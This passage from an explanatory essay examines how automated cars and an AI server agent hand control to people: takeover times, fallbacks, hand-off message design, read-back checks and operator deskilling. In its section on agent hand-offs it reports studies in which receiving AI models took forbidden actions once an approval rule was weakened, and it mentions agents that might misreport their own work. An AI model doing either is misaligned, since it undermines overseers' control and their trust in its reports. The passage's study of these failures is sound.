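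The choice of *T* can change the design. Suppose a failing migration passes through five stages, twenty minutes apart: normal running, rising errors, a growing backlog, nearly full disks, and full disks. If the engineer needs 40 minutes to respond, the agent can wait until the backlog starts to grow, so it calls her less often. If she needs an hour, it must call as soon as errors rise, including on nights when they would have gone away by themselves. If she needs 100 minutes, no alert is early enough, because the disks are full 80 minutes after the start. Li and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that every failure is at least *T* steps from the starting state.

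Their example is a car, A, that must keep another car, B, in sight on a road divided into squares. A third car, C, can pull in and block both the view and the path. No automatic controller can rule this out, so the program produced a controller with three triggers, each a particular combination of moves in which C comes forward in the next lane. With *T* set to 1, the driver gets at least one step's notice.

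In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) discuss this method as part of a survey of what a controller should do when it cannot guarantee success. They value comparing the surroundings' actual behavior with the counterstrategy because it prevents alarms when other cars could cause trouble but don't. They also point out that calling a person is an option only in some settings.

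The guarantee depends on a fixed reaction time, *T*, for each driver. *T* can differ between drivers, and Li and colleagues cite values of 1 to 2.5 seconds. If a driver takes longer than *T*, the guarantee expires before they touch the wheel. "Minimally intervening" is also relative to the costs in step 4, which treat all possible moves of the surroundings as equally likely. Real traffic does not behave like that, so the triggers with the lowest calculated cost may call the driver too often.

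The proof also covers only the time before the person takes over, because the model allows them to do anything after that. A counterstrategy defeats every controller that has the same controls and must follow the same rules. The driver has the same controls, so if car C continues in the worst possible way, the driver will lose sight of car B too. A person can help if the traffic behaves better than the worst case, or by breaking a rule that the machine had to follow, such as the requirement to follow car B. Being *T* steps from failure therefore gives the driver time to respond, but it does not make the state recoverable.

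### Looking further ahead, and modelling the person

*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving drivers earlier notice by simulating where the car's current plan leads. A planning program runs the plan forward in a simplified model of the road. A second program compares each predicted future with formal descriptions of dangerous situations and rates it by the number and severity of those it contains. If the plan leads to something the car can't reliably handle, such as roadworks, the planner first looks for an alternative, which might avoid the hand-off. If there is none, the car can ask the driver to take over early instead of sounding an alarm when it gets there.

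Wiehr and colleagues present a concept and a plan for a simulator study, but report no results and prove no guarantees. The study would compare a plain alarm with an alarm preceded by an early request, an alarm followed by an explanation, and all three together. The benefit depends on whether the simplified model contains the danger. A planner can warn early of mapped roadworks, but not of a load that falls off the lorry in front.

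Neither approach describes how a person behaves after taking over. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) includes uncertain and imperfect operators, using the example of a partly autonomous drone that surveys a road network. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) goes further and synthesises a controller against a model of the person.

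The method starts with a simulated driver written in ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture*, which is a program that imitates human perception, memory and choice in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with many sequences of gaps to the car in front and records how it accelerates or brakes. The algorithm uses these responses to build a much smaller model with 13 states and 52 transitions. Another program then searches for a strategy that prevents the car from hitting the one ahead as long as the driver behaves like the small model. This strategy accepts the driver's choices while the gap is safe, gives a hint when the gap shrinks, and brakes by itself when a collision is close.

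The same search could test whether a modelled driver can safely receive control, although emergency braking takes control away from the driver. Its guarantee would hold only if the 13-state model resembles the ACT-R driver and the ACT-R driver resembles real drivers. Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried the method on one lane with one car ahead, and they added the timing by hand. They plan to run the controller against the full simulation and use any failures to improve the 13-state model.

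The small model is also deterministic, so the same history always produces the same response. That is a serious limitation for hand-offs, because much of the danger comes from the occasional person who responds far more slowly than usual.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeover delays far more often for drivers than for on-call engineers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. Researchers generally stop timing the takeover when the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or moves the brake pedal more than 10%.

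An earlier meta-analysis they cite covered 520 takeover cases from published studies. The average of the mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, but the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average is therefore of little use to a designer who doesn't know where in that range their drivers are likely to fall.

Part of the variation comes from the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. The effect of age is less clear. In an experiment where both groups were reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61, but the traffic experiment found no significant difference by age. Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that may affect takeover time, and many of them are connected, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one.

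Takeovers look faster on real roads than in simulators. From four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 cases, Liang and colleagues calculate an average of about 1.14 seconds, with manufacturers' means ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They take this as a reason for caution about simulator results. But manufacturers typically employ test drivers to watch the road, so the difference may have more to do with attention than with simulators. Designers should not use the real-road average for someone who is reading.

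Takeover times are also *right-skewed*, which means that a minority of drivers take much longer than the average. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, which is within the range for single experiments. Half of drivers then respond within 2.4 seconds, but it takes 7.9 seconds for 99% of them to respond and 11.7 seconds for 99.9%. At 120 kilometres per hour, the car covers 390 metres in 11.7 seconds. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give only 7.4 seconds for 99.9%.

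These percentiles depend heavily on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 3 seconds and the mean stayed the same, it would take almost 29 seconds for 99.9% of drivers to take over. A manufacturer would have to observe many thousands of takeovers to measure the slowest one in a thousand directly, and most experiments involve far fewer. Estimates of the extreme values therefore depend mainly on the shape of the distribution the analyst has chosen.

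### Why the first action doesn't show understanding

A driver can turn the wheel before working out what is wrong. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues review, drivers given seven seconds' notice took 2.89 seconds on average to act but still had low situation awareness. With five seconds' notice, they took 2.10 seconds. In general, shorter notice produces faster but worse takeovers, because people overreact. A manufacturer that judged its alerts by takeover time alone could therefore improve its results by alarming drivers, even if they took over less well.

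Even attentive drivers often take over while the situation is still getting worse. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of ordinary drives by 364 people. The cars had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The recordings show what happens around the moment of transfer. They do not provide takeover times comparable to Liang and colleagues' figures, because the drivers mostly took over on their own initiative.

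Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept to the lane or followed the car ahead, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at junctions. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system had switched off. The switch to manual control is therefore a poor marker of when the person starts to act.

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou measured *time to collision*, the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. Some of this drop is expected, because the gap keeps shrinking until somebody brakes hard enough. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

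These drivers were supposed to be watching, and they usually chose when to take over. A driver who has been reading responds later and knows less about the situation. A designer's estimate of *K*(*t*) therefore has to cover both the car's safety at the moment of takeover and the seconds in which the driver's first response takes effect.

The engineer can also act before she understands the problem. A command to restart a server is deliberate and might count as her first control action, but she could type it half asleep. The restart might also clear the temporary records that would have shown her what went wrong.

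### Choosing the time budget

Studies often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues find that recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because studies measure success differently. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. The right amount of notice also depends on speed. One experiment found seven seconds suitable at 100 to 130 kilometres per hour but too long at 80.

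Instead of one fixed number, Liang and colleagues propose

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The *takeover buffer* is extra time that the designer adds in advance to cover errors in the predicted takeover time and to give the driver some time to steer or brake without panic. The car would predict the takeover time from information such as the surrounding traffic and whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. Liang and colleagues subtracted typical takeover times from the budgets that earlier studies had recommended. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6, so most of a recommended budget is time after the typical driver has already acted.

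In an experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit. The table applies the 4-second buffer to the lognormal distribution above. The second column gives the share of drivers who have not acted by the end of the budget, and the third gives the share who have not acted when 4 seconds remain.

| Time budget | No action before it ends | No action with 4 seconds left |
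|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 7.5% | 95% |
| 7 seconds | 1.8% | 33% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 15 seconds | 0.02% | 0.15% |

A seven-second budget looks adequate if the driver only has to do something in time, but it would leave a third of drivers with less than four seconds to deal with the roadworks. The table overstates the problem for short budgets and understates it for long ones, because people take over faster when they have less time. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which takeovers without any urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer therefore cannot assume that *P*(*t*) measured with one budget holds for another.

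The definition of a recoverable state combines these risks. To illustrate with invented failure rates, suppose that drivers who act with at least four seconds left fail once in 2,000 times, those who act later fail once in ten, and the fallback fails once in twenty. With a ten-second budget, the car then stays safe 99.6% of the time, so the state is not recoverable at the 99.9% level. More than four-fifths of the failures involve drivers who took over late, so counting only the drivers who never respond can miss most of the danger. With a 15-second budget, the car stays safe 99.94% of the time and the state passes.

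Liang and colleagues suggest that outcomes follow an upside-down U, improving as the notice grows past the takeover time and then slowly getting worse. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. Regularly giving generous notice could also make them complacent.

The left side of the curve has much better support than the right. Liang and colleagues infer the curve's shape from earlier findings without measuring it, and they call for experiments to measure it. Their outcome measure includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety. They say safety stays high when the budget is too long, and most of the decline comes from annoyance and wasted time. Based on the curve, a manufacturer that cares mainly about preventing crashes has little reason to keep budgets short unless drivers begin to ignore the requests.

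The designer often can't choose a longer time budget, because the budget ends when the car reaches the problem. A car that detects roadworks 250 metres ahead has 7.5 seconds at 120 kilometres per hour and 15 seconds at 60. Slowing down before or during the request therefore gives the driver more time, and it also makes the driver's mistakes less serious. The server agent can do the same by moving one server at a time when errors first appear. Friday also gained time, by moving a meeting. For both the car and the server agent, slowing down turns an unrecoverable state into a recoverable one.

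### When nobody answers

Some receivers will not respond to any amount of notice. The driver may have fainted, or the engineer's phone may have no signal. The fallback then has to make the task safe without them.

For cars, the goal is a *minimal risk condition*. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within their rules while they operate, summarises the definition in SAE J3016 as a state that accounts for both the risk of continuing and the risk of stopping. *ARC-2* criticises rules that equate removing a system's authority with stopping the machine. For example, a robot lifting a patient should not lose power halfway.

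The protocol in *ARC-2* therefore works in stages. The machine first slows down and limits itself to what it needs to finish the current action. It brings that action to a safe intermediate point, for instance by returning the patient to a supported position or putting down a load. It requests a takeover by a qualified operator only after reaching that point, and it reports its state, the reason for the request and what the handover requires. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a controlled stop. An immediate emergency stop remains available when the machine breaches a basic safety limit.

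The order is useful because a person who receives control at a safe resting point doesn't have to hurry. Once the patient is lying down, a five-minute wait for the operator does little harm. A car at speed has no such resting point in its lane, so takeover time matters much more in driving.

A reliable fallback also reduces the notice that people need. With the lognormal distribution above, 1.8% of drivers fail to act within seven seconds. If the car can stop safely in 95% of those cases, only 0.09% of all handovers end badly because nobody responded. Without a fallback, the car would have to give almost 12 seconds' notice to achieve the same rate. But drivers who respond late are still a problem, because the car has given them control and its fallback may no longer be active.

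Whether a software agent can stop cleanly depends on where it is in its work, because forcing a program to end at an arbitrary moment can leave shared data half-changed. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for making AI assistants more secure, lets an operator pause or stop an agent, but the agent stops only at explicit checkpoints. An agent that hangs between checkpoints will not stop when asked, so a company would still need a way to cut off the agent's access, just as *ARC-2* keeps an emergency stop.

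At a checkpoint, the server agent has two obvious fallbacks. It can *roll back*, undoing its changes and returning to the old database, which suits changes that are easy to undo and that nobody has used yet. Or it can *freeze*, making no further changes, which is suitable when the mixture of old and new can run until morning.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

On an empty road in daylight, a car can usually stop in its lane without much risk. But suppose it loses the lane markings just after a blind bend, on a motorway with no hard shoulder, and its driver doesn't respond. If it stops there, the next lorry may hit it. A rule that always required stopping would leave it there, whereas the comparison in the minimal risk condition would favour driving on slowly, with the hazard lights flashing, to a straight stretch or an emergency bay.

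This works only if the car can still follow the road. The car requested the hand-off because it had lost the lane markings, so a fallback that steers by them will also fail. The fallback might instead follow the vehicle ahead or use a stored map. In general, *F* is high only if the fallback does not need the ability whose failure caused the hand-off. A designer who estimates the two probabilities separately will overlook this connection.

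Both software fallbacks can fail in the same migration. If the agent freezes it, the backlog still fills the disks by morning. If the agent rolls it back after three hours by restoring the old copy of the database, every order customers placed in those three hours disappears. A rollback also can't recall emails the system has already sent. Preparing before the job starts lets the agent roll back without losing orders. For example, the system can store each new record in both formats until the engineer has confirmed the change.

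Some tasks have no resting point. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system that must serve every plane as long as fewer than 100 arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, a controller built only to meet that specification may stop serving any of them without violating it. They argue that it should carry on as well as it can, for example by responding a little more slowly or leaving only the extra planes waiting.

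A fallback for such a task has to keep working, perhaps at a lower standard, until someone takes over. Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers only a fixed number of steps after the call, which would not be enough for an airport whose controllers are slow to respond. If a system can neither stop safely nor keep going for as long as people might need, no amount of notice during the task will help. In that case, the server agent should not begin the migration until an engineer is awake.

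## What the receiver must be told, and how to check that it was understood

Plenty of notice doesn't help an engineer who spends it finding out what the agent already knew. If she has three hours before the disks fill but doesn't know which servers have moved, she will spend much of that time reading logs.

### From situation awareness to a message

A hand-off message should have one part for each level of situation awareness. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. The receiver needs to know that the door is locked, that it blocks the way to the current goal, and that they will soon need a particular key.

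An engineer who knew the same three things about her servers could still make things worse. She might repeat a fix that has already failed, break a promise the company has made to its finance department, or treat the agent's guess about the cause as fact. So the message also has to cover what the agent has tried, which commitments and limits still apply, and what is uncertain.

How much the sender should interpret depends on the receiver. Bishop and colleagues contrast two mnemonics that people use at shift changes. SBAR, from hospitals, centres on an interpretation of the patient's condition. PRAWNS, from air traffic control, lists separate facts such as the runway in use and the air pressure, and the incoming controller works out what they mean. A list of facts suits someone who does the same job every day, but the engineer has never seen this mixture of servers and needs more interpretation.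 A driver has time for only a few words, such as "Roadworks, left lane closed".

Here is a poor message from the server agent:

> Migration alert: elevated write errors. 20 of 40 servers complete. Several fixes attempted without success. Restoring the backup may need sign-off from finance. Please investigate. Full log attached (4,100 lines).

Everything in it is true. But it gives no deadline, and a tired engineer could easily conclude that she should restore the backup and sort out the paperwork in the morning. A better message would be:

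> Please take over by 05:30. I have paused the migration with 20 of 40 servers moved. Customers can still order, and we have lost no orders. The moved servers save orders in a format that the other 20 can't read, so unread orders are piling up. At this rate the disks will be full at about 06:30, and the shop will stop taking orders. I restarted the order queue at 03:02 and 03:06, but the errors came back within a minute both times. I think the new format is causing them, but I haven't tested that. Restoring the midnight backup requires approval from the finance manager on call, because it would erase every order since midnight. If you need more time, you can move the unread orders to the spare disk. I can't access that disk and don't know how much space it has. If nobody has taken over by 05:30, I will close the shop to new orders.

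The engineer may still want the full log, but a link is enough for that.

### What hospitals have learned

The best evidence that better hand-off messages prevent harm comes from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. I-PASS, a programme for these conversations, is named after the five things they should cover: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

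Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a handoff programme in nine children's units in the United States and Canada. They measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured errors again in the same months a year later. Besides a mnemonic, the programme included a two-hour workshop and role-plays for junior doctors, observation and feedback from senior doctors, and posters on the wards.

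Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The doctors who classified each incident didn't know whether it came from before or after the change. The rate of unpreventable adverse events hardly changed (3.0 per 100 before and 2.8 after), which makes it less likely that the later patients were just healthier.

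But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on without the programme. If the hospitals were also improving in other ways, such as through new software or more staff, the measured effect of I-PASS would include those gains. The nine hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is an unlikely explanation, but a general trend towards safer care remains plausible. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, calls I-PASS the "gold standard", whereas The Hospitalist (2015), a publication for hospital doctors, concludes only that it "might reduce" errors and harm. The cautious wording fits the study's design better, and only six of the nine hospitals had a significant fall in errors.

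Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell which part of it worked. A company that has its agent fill in five headings copies the mnemonic but leaves out the training, the feedback and the conversation.

Better messages also don't guarantee better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic hand-offs. Eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. These outcomes have many causes, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

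Hospitals also struggle to keep staff using the format, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (2020) calls its most evident limitation. An AI sender can fill in every heading every time, but the receiver's part will still depend on a person's willingness to do it.

### Combining the log with the sender's account

A complete set of headings doesn't help if the information under them is wrong. The server agent has two sources for its message, the system's log of what happened and its own account of what it was trying to do. Bishop and colleagues studied how to combine two such sources when the sender is a person.

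Thirteen students played a game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients in different rooms. A memory puzzle interrupted their play, and after ten minutes they had to stop and write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The game's log recorded where each player went and what they picked up, but not what the patients told them.

The researchers' program turned both sources into short facts of the same form, such as "Lily needs the red medicine". It marked each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict, and dropped facts that later events had made outdated, such as Lily's need for the medicine once she had it. A language model then wrote a report from the remaining facts.

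The researchers scored each report by estimating how much searching it would save a successor. A report that gave a patient's room received full credit, and one that narrowed five possible rooms to two received 1 − 2/5, or 60%. They counted the harm from false statements separately, because they send the successor to the wrong place.

The merged reports saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the students' own reports, and they also saved significantly more than reports from the log alone. Misinformation in the merged reports added a median of 46 units of searching, compared with 136 for the students' reports and zero for the log. Adding the students' accounts to the log therefore made the reports more useful but less reliable than the log alone. Most of the remaining errors were details that students had misremembered and the log could not check.

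When the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, summarised both sources directly, its reports saved about as much searching but had a misinformation cost of 180, worse than the students' own reports. It repeated the students' mistakes and added new ones. Merging may not keep this advantage with newer models. With GPT-5.6-terra, direct summaries saved more searching than any other kind of report and contained no more misinformation than merged ones.

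Keeping the facts separate also lets somebody check where each one came from, and this benefit doesn't depend on the model. Bishop and colleagues' program recorded the sources but left them out of the finished reports. The engineer would want to see them, because the two restarts are in the log, while the explanation about formats is only the agent's opinion. The difference matters more if an agent might misreport its own work.

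The program could also write either a long report with every known fact or a short one about only the unfinished tasks. The short reports saved about as much searching as the long ones, and about 70% more searching per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A receiver who is short on time seems to lose very little when the report leaves out finished work.

Nobody in the study took over a game, so all the savings are estimates for an imaginary successor. The researchers also deliberately kept conversations out of the log, which probably made the students' accounts more valuable than they would be with a fuller log. Advice earned no credit in the scoring, although it made up about a third of the clauses in the students' reports. For example, students advised focusing on one patient at a time. The server agent might have similar advice to pass on, for instance that the disk alarm runs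 ten minutes late.

### What gets lost between AI agents

By the time an agent pages the engineer, the work may have passed through several agents, or one agent may have summarised its own history several times to save space. She then receives a summary of summaries. Two studies from 2026 examine what information is lost in such messages, though the receivers in both were language models, not people.

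*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that forbid an action until someone has met a condition. In one example, a company wants to send a document to a supplier, but the security team hasn't approved it. The first model detects this, but its hand-off message describes the approval as a formality, and the receiving model sends the document. The poor message about the backup has the same flaw, because "may need sign-off" doesn't make clear that the action is forbidden until someone signs off.

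The researchers ran 1,296 trials in which the first model had correctly identified the rule. When they passed the rule on unchanged, every message preserved it and no receiver broke it. After a simulated chain of summaries, 97.2% of messages had weakened or lost the rule, and receivers took the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. Messages that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the rule less often (76.7%), but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%). A company that counted only forbidden actions would therefore miss many messages that had weakened or lost the rule.

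Sun and colleagues recommend four fields for each rule: that the receiver must stop, what condition has to be met, who can settle it, and what the receiver may do meanwhile. The good message has all four in its paragraph about the backup. Adding these fields to 64 damaged messages reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a separate test, adding only the instruction to stop also reduced them to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%.

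These rates would probably differ for people. The researchers told the receiving models to treat the message as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone, whereas an experienced engineer might become suspicious if told that an approval is a formality. The tasks were also invented, with a short list of possible actions. The damage to the messages is more relevant to human receivers than the rates are, since an engineer can't follow a rule that is missing from the message unless she already knows it.

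*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compares formats for passing on the same work. On 739 invented tasks, a model had to continue a conversation, a customer order or a report on unfinished coding. It received the full history, the most recent part of the transcript, a prose summary, or a *structured state*, which lists the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The last three were matched in length. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4.

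| What the receiving model got | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Structured state was the best of the short formats. The comparison slightly favoured it, because some summaries were cut off at the length limit and the structured state for coding reports had extra information about the required answer. On the 429 tasks without these problems, it still beat the summary by about three points. With structured state, all six models met every requirement on a larger share of tasks, although the average score of one, Kimi K2, fell.

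Results from a separate set of 300 coding tasks suggest that this is because the most recent events aren't necessarily what the receiver most needs. Structured state kept 93% of the relevant file locations that had come up earlier, compared with 13% for the recent transcript.

Of the formats an agent could actually send, the full history worked best, but a person can't read thousands of lines as quickly as a model can. Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met all the requirements much less often than when the researchers gave it the correct current state. Working out the current state from the history is a separate task, and the sender is usually better placed to do it than someone who has just woken up.

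Receivers also sometimes ignored information they had received. In 19 tasks, the structured state recorded that an address update was complete, but the receiving model repeated the update in two of 114 attempts. Such errors were rare, but a better message would not have prevented them, because the information was already there.

### Acceptance and read-back

*Read-back* checks whether the receiver has understood the information. The receiver restates the situation, and the sender corrects any mistakes before control passes. Suppose the engineer replies, "Orders from the moved servers are stuck, so I'll restore the midnight backup and try again tomorrow." The agent can point out that this would erase three hours of orders. If she had only tapped "acknowledge", the agent could not have caught the mistake.

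A person can repeat a sentence without understanding it, so having the receiver use the information is a better check than having them repeat it. For example, the agent might ask the receiver what would happen to last night's orders if she restored the backup. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) call this approach "tested handover" in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*. The receiving team has to explain the scope of the work, apply what it knows, find the right experts and name the open questions.

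Some commercial products have AI agents that pass customers to human staff. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The documentation for these three products doesn't describe any test of whether the person receiving the information has understood it. Companies that use them may have their own checks, and a misunderstanding about a late parcel is usually easy to fix. A company that used the same design to hand control of its servers from AI to staff would be taking a much larger risk.

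Zhu and colleagues warn that a successful read-back doesn't prove full understanding, and that checking understanding doesn't authorise the transfer. The engineer therefore needs to take control explicitly in a separate step, and the agent needs to confirm that it has given up its access. Until then, the agent remains responsible for keeping the servers safe.

Little direct evidence supports read-back. I-PASS included it, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the rest of the programme, and Zhu and colleagues assess their designs only on hypothetical cases. The main argument for read-back is that it can catch a kind of mistake that a better message alone cannot.

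### Whether there is time to check

A receiver in an emergency may have no time for questions. The hospital results are somewhat reassuring, because spoken hand-offs took 2.4 minutes per patient before I-PASS began and 2.5 minutes after. But those doctors had trained for these hand-offs, and they were awake and expecting the conversation.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the cost of the delay and the cost of a mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that one engineer in twenty would misread the message and restore the backup, erasing orders worth £60,000, and that a read-back catches half of these mistakes. The read-back saves 1/40 × £60,000, or £1,500, on average. While the shop is still taking orders and the disks are hours from full, a minute's delay costs almost nothing. Once the disks are full, the shop loses about £333 a minute if customers keep trying to order at the same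 rate. A one-minute check would still be worthwhile, but a five-minute check would cost £1,667, which is more than it saves.

The agent can also limit the check to actions that nobody can undo. It could let the engineer move orders to the spare disk immediately and ask its question only if she tries to restore the backup. She needs a way to overrule the agent, because it may misjudge her answer or be wrong about the backup.

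In a car, a read-back would take most of a ten-second budget. The car can instead check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are on the wheel, which takes no time away from driving. A driver can pass both checks without noticing that the left lane is closed, so the manufacturer has to allow for this when it sets the time budget and designs the fallback.

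## What changes as the AI becomes more capable

A better server agent would finish many of the migrations that the present one hands over, so it would wake the engineer less often. But when it did call her, she might be less able to help. The argument for this has four premises: hand-offs become rarer, so people lose practice; the remaining cases are the hardest; each hand-off follows more unsupervised work; and the machine acts faster than a person can follow. Some of these premises have much better support than others, and a more capable agent could also use its abilities to make hand-offs easier.

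### Losing practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants whose designers automated the work because they considered people unreliable, yet still expected people to take over when the automation failed. An experienced operator can adjust a process with few changes and bring the output smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own corrections.

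People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience. A company faces the same problem when the engineers who used to move databases by hand retire and their replacements have only watched an agent do it.

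Watching an automated system does not keep people ready to take over from it. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She reasons from earlier studies, so her paper explains why skills should fade but does not measure how quickly.

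Someone who is out of the loop can also have all the necessary skills but not know what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the "loop" here is mainly one of information. A good hand-off message can't restore a lost skill, but it can restore missing information within minutes.

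Recent evidence on whether people lose skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, where such a tool was on for some days and off for others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

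The later patients also included more men, who have more adenomas, but were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

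Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill, so a change of habit seems at least as plausible. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when an AI tool was marking it. Doctors who get used to searching less may continue to do so when the tool is off.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI tool. They counted the examinations that detected at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more, and found no significant loss of skill.

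| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The lasting rise among the inexperienced doctors disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right if the loss is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The studies' different measures might also explain their different results. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any decline may have been in finding small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

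An engineer who works without her agent only when it fails is more like the Polish doctors, since she uses it the rest of the time. But the doctors in both countries still handled the camera and made every decision, so they got much more practice than people who hand over a whole job to a machine.

### When approval becomes automatic

Having a company's engineers approve the agent's actions may not keep them involved, because people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this as "approval fatigue".

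Suppose the server agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would cause serious damage. The engineer would see a harmful request about once per working week. If she approved everything unread, she would still be right 99.9% of the time, and until the damage happened her record would look the same as a careful colleague's. With a better agent that makes one harmful request in 10,000, harmful requests would come about ten weeks apart, and she would have even less reason to read each request.

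*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures on a related problem, alert fatigue. Computer security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day in 2023. They could not deal with 67% of them, and they said 83% were false alarms. In clinical settings, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid. It is reasonable to ignore a type of alarm that is almost always wrong, but people then respond more slowly to real ones. Approval requests may be worse in one respect, because the agent waits for an answer. People can't just ignore the request, and the quickest way to get rid of it is to say yes.

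Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overseeing AI agents erodes the attention, judgement and expertise that oversight requires. They argue that the way companies currently build and deploy agents contributes to this. Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data. The most relevant evidence they cite is that experienced programmers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite programmers' own accounts of struggling to stay attentive, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity.

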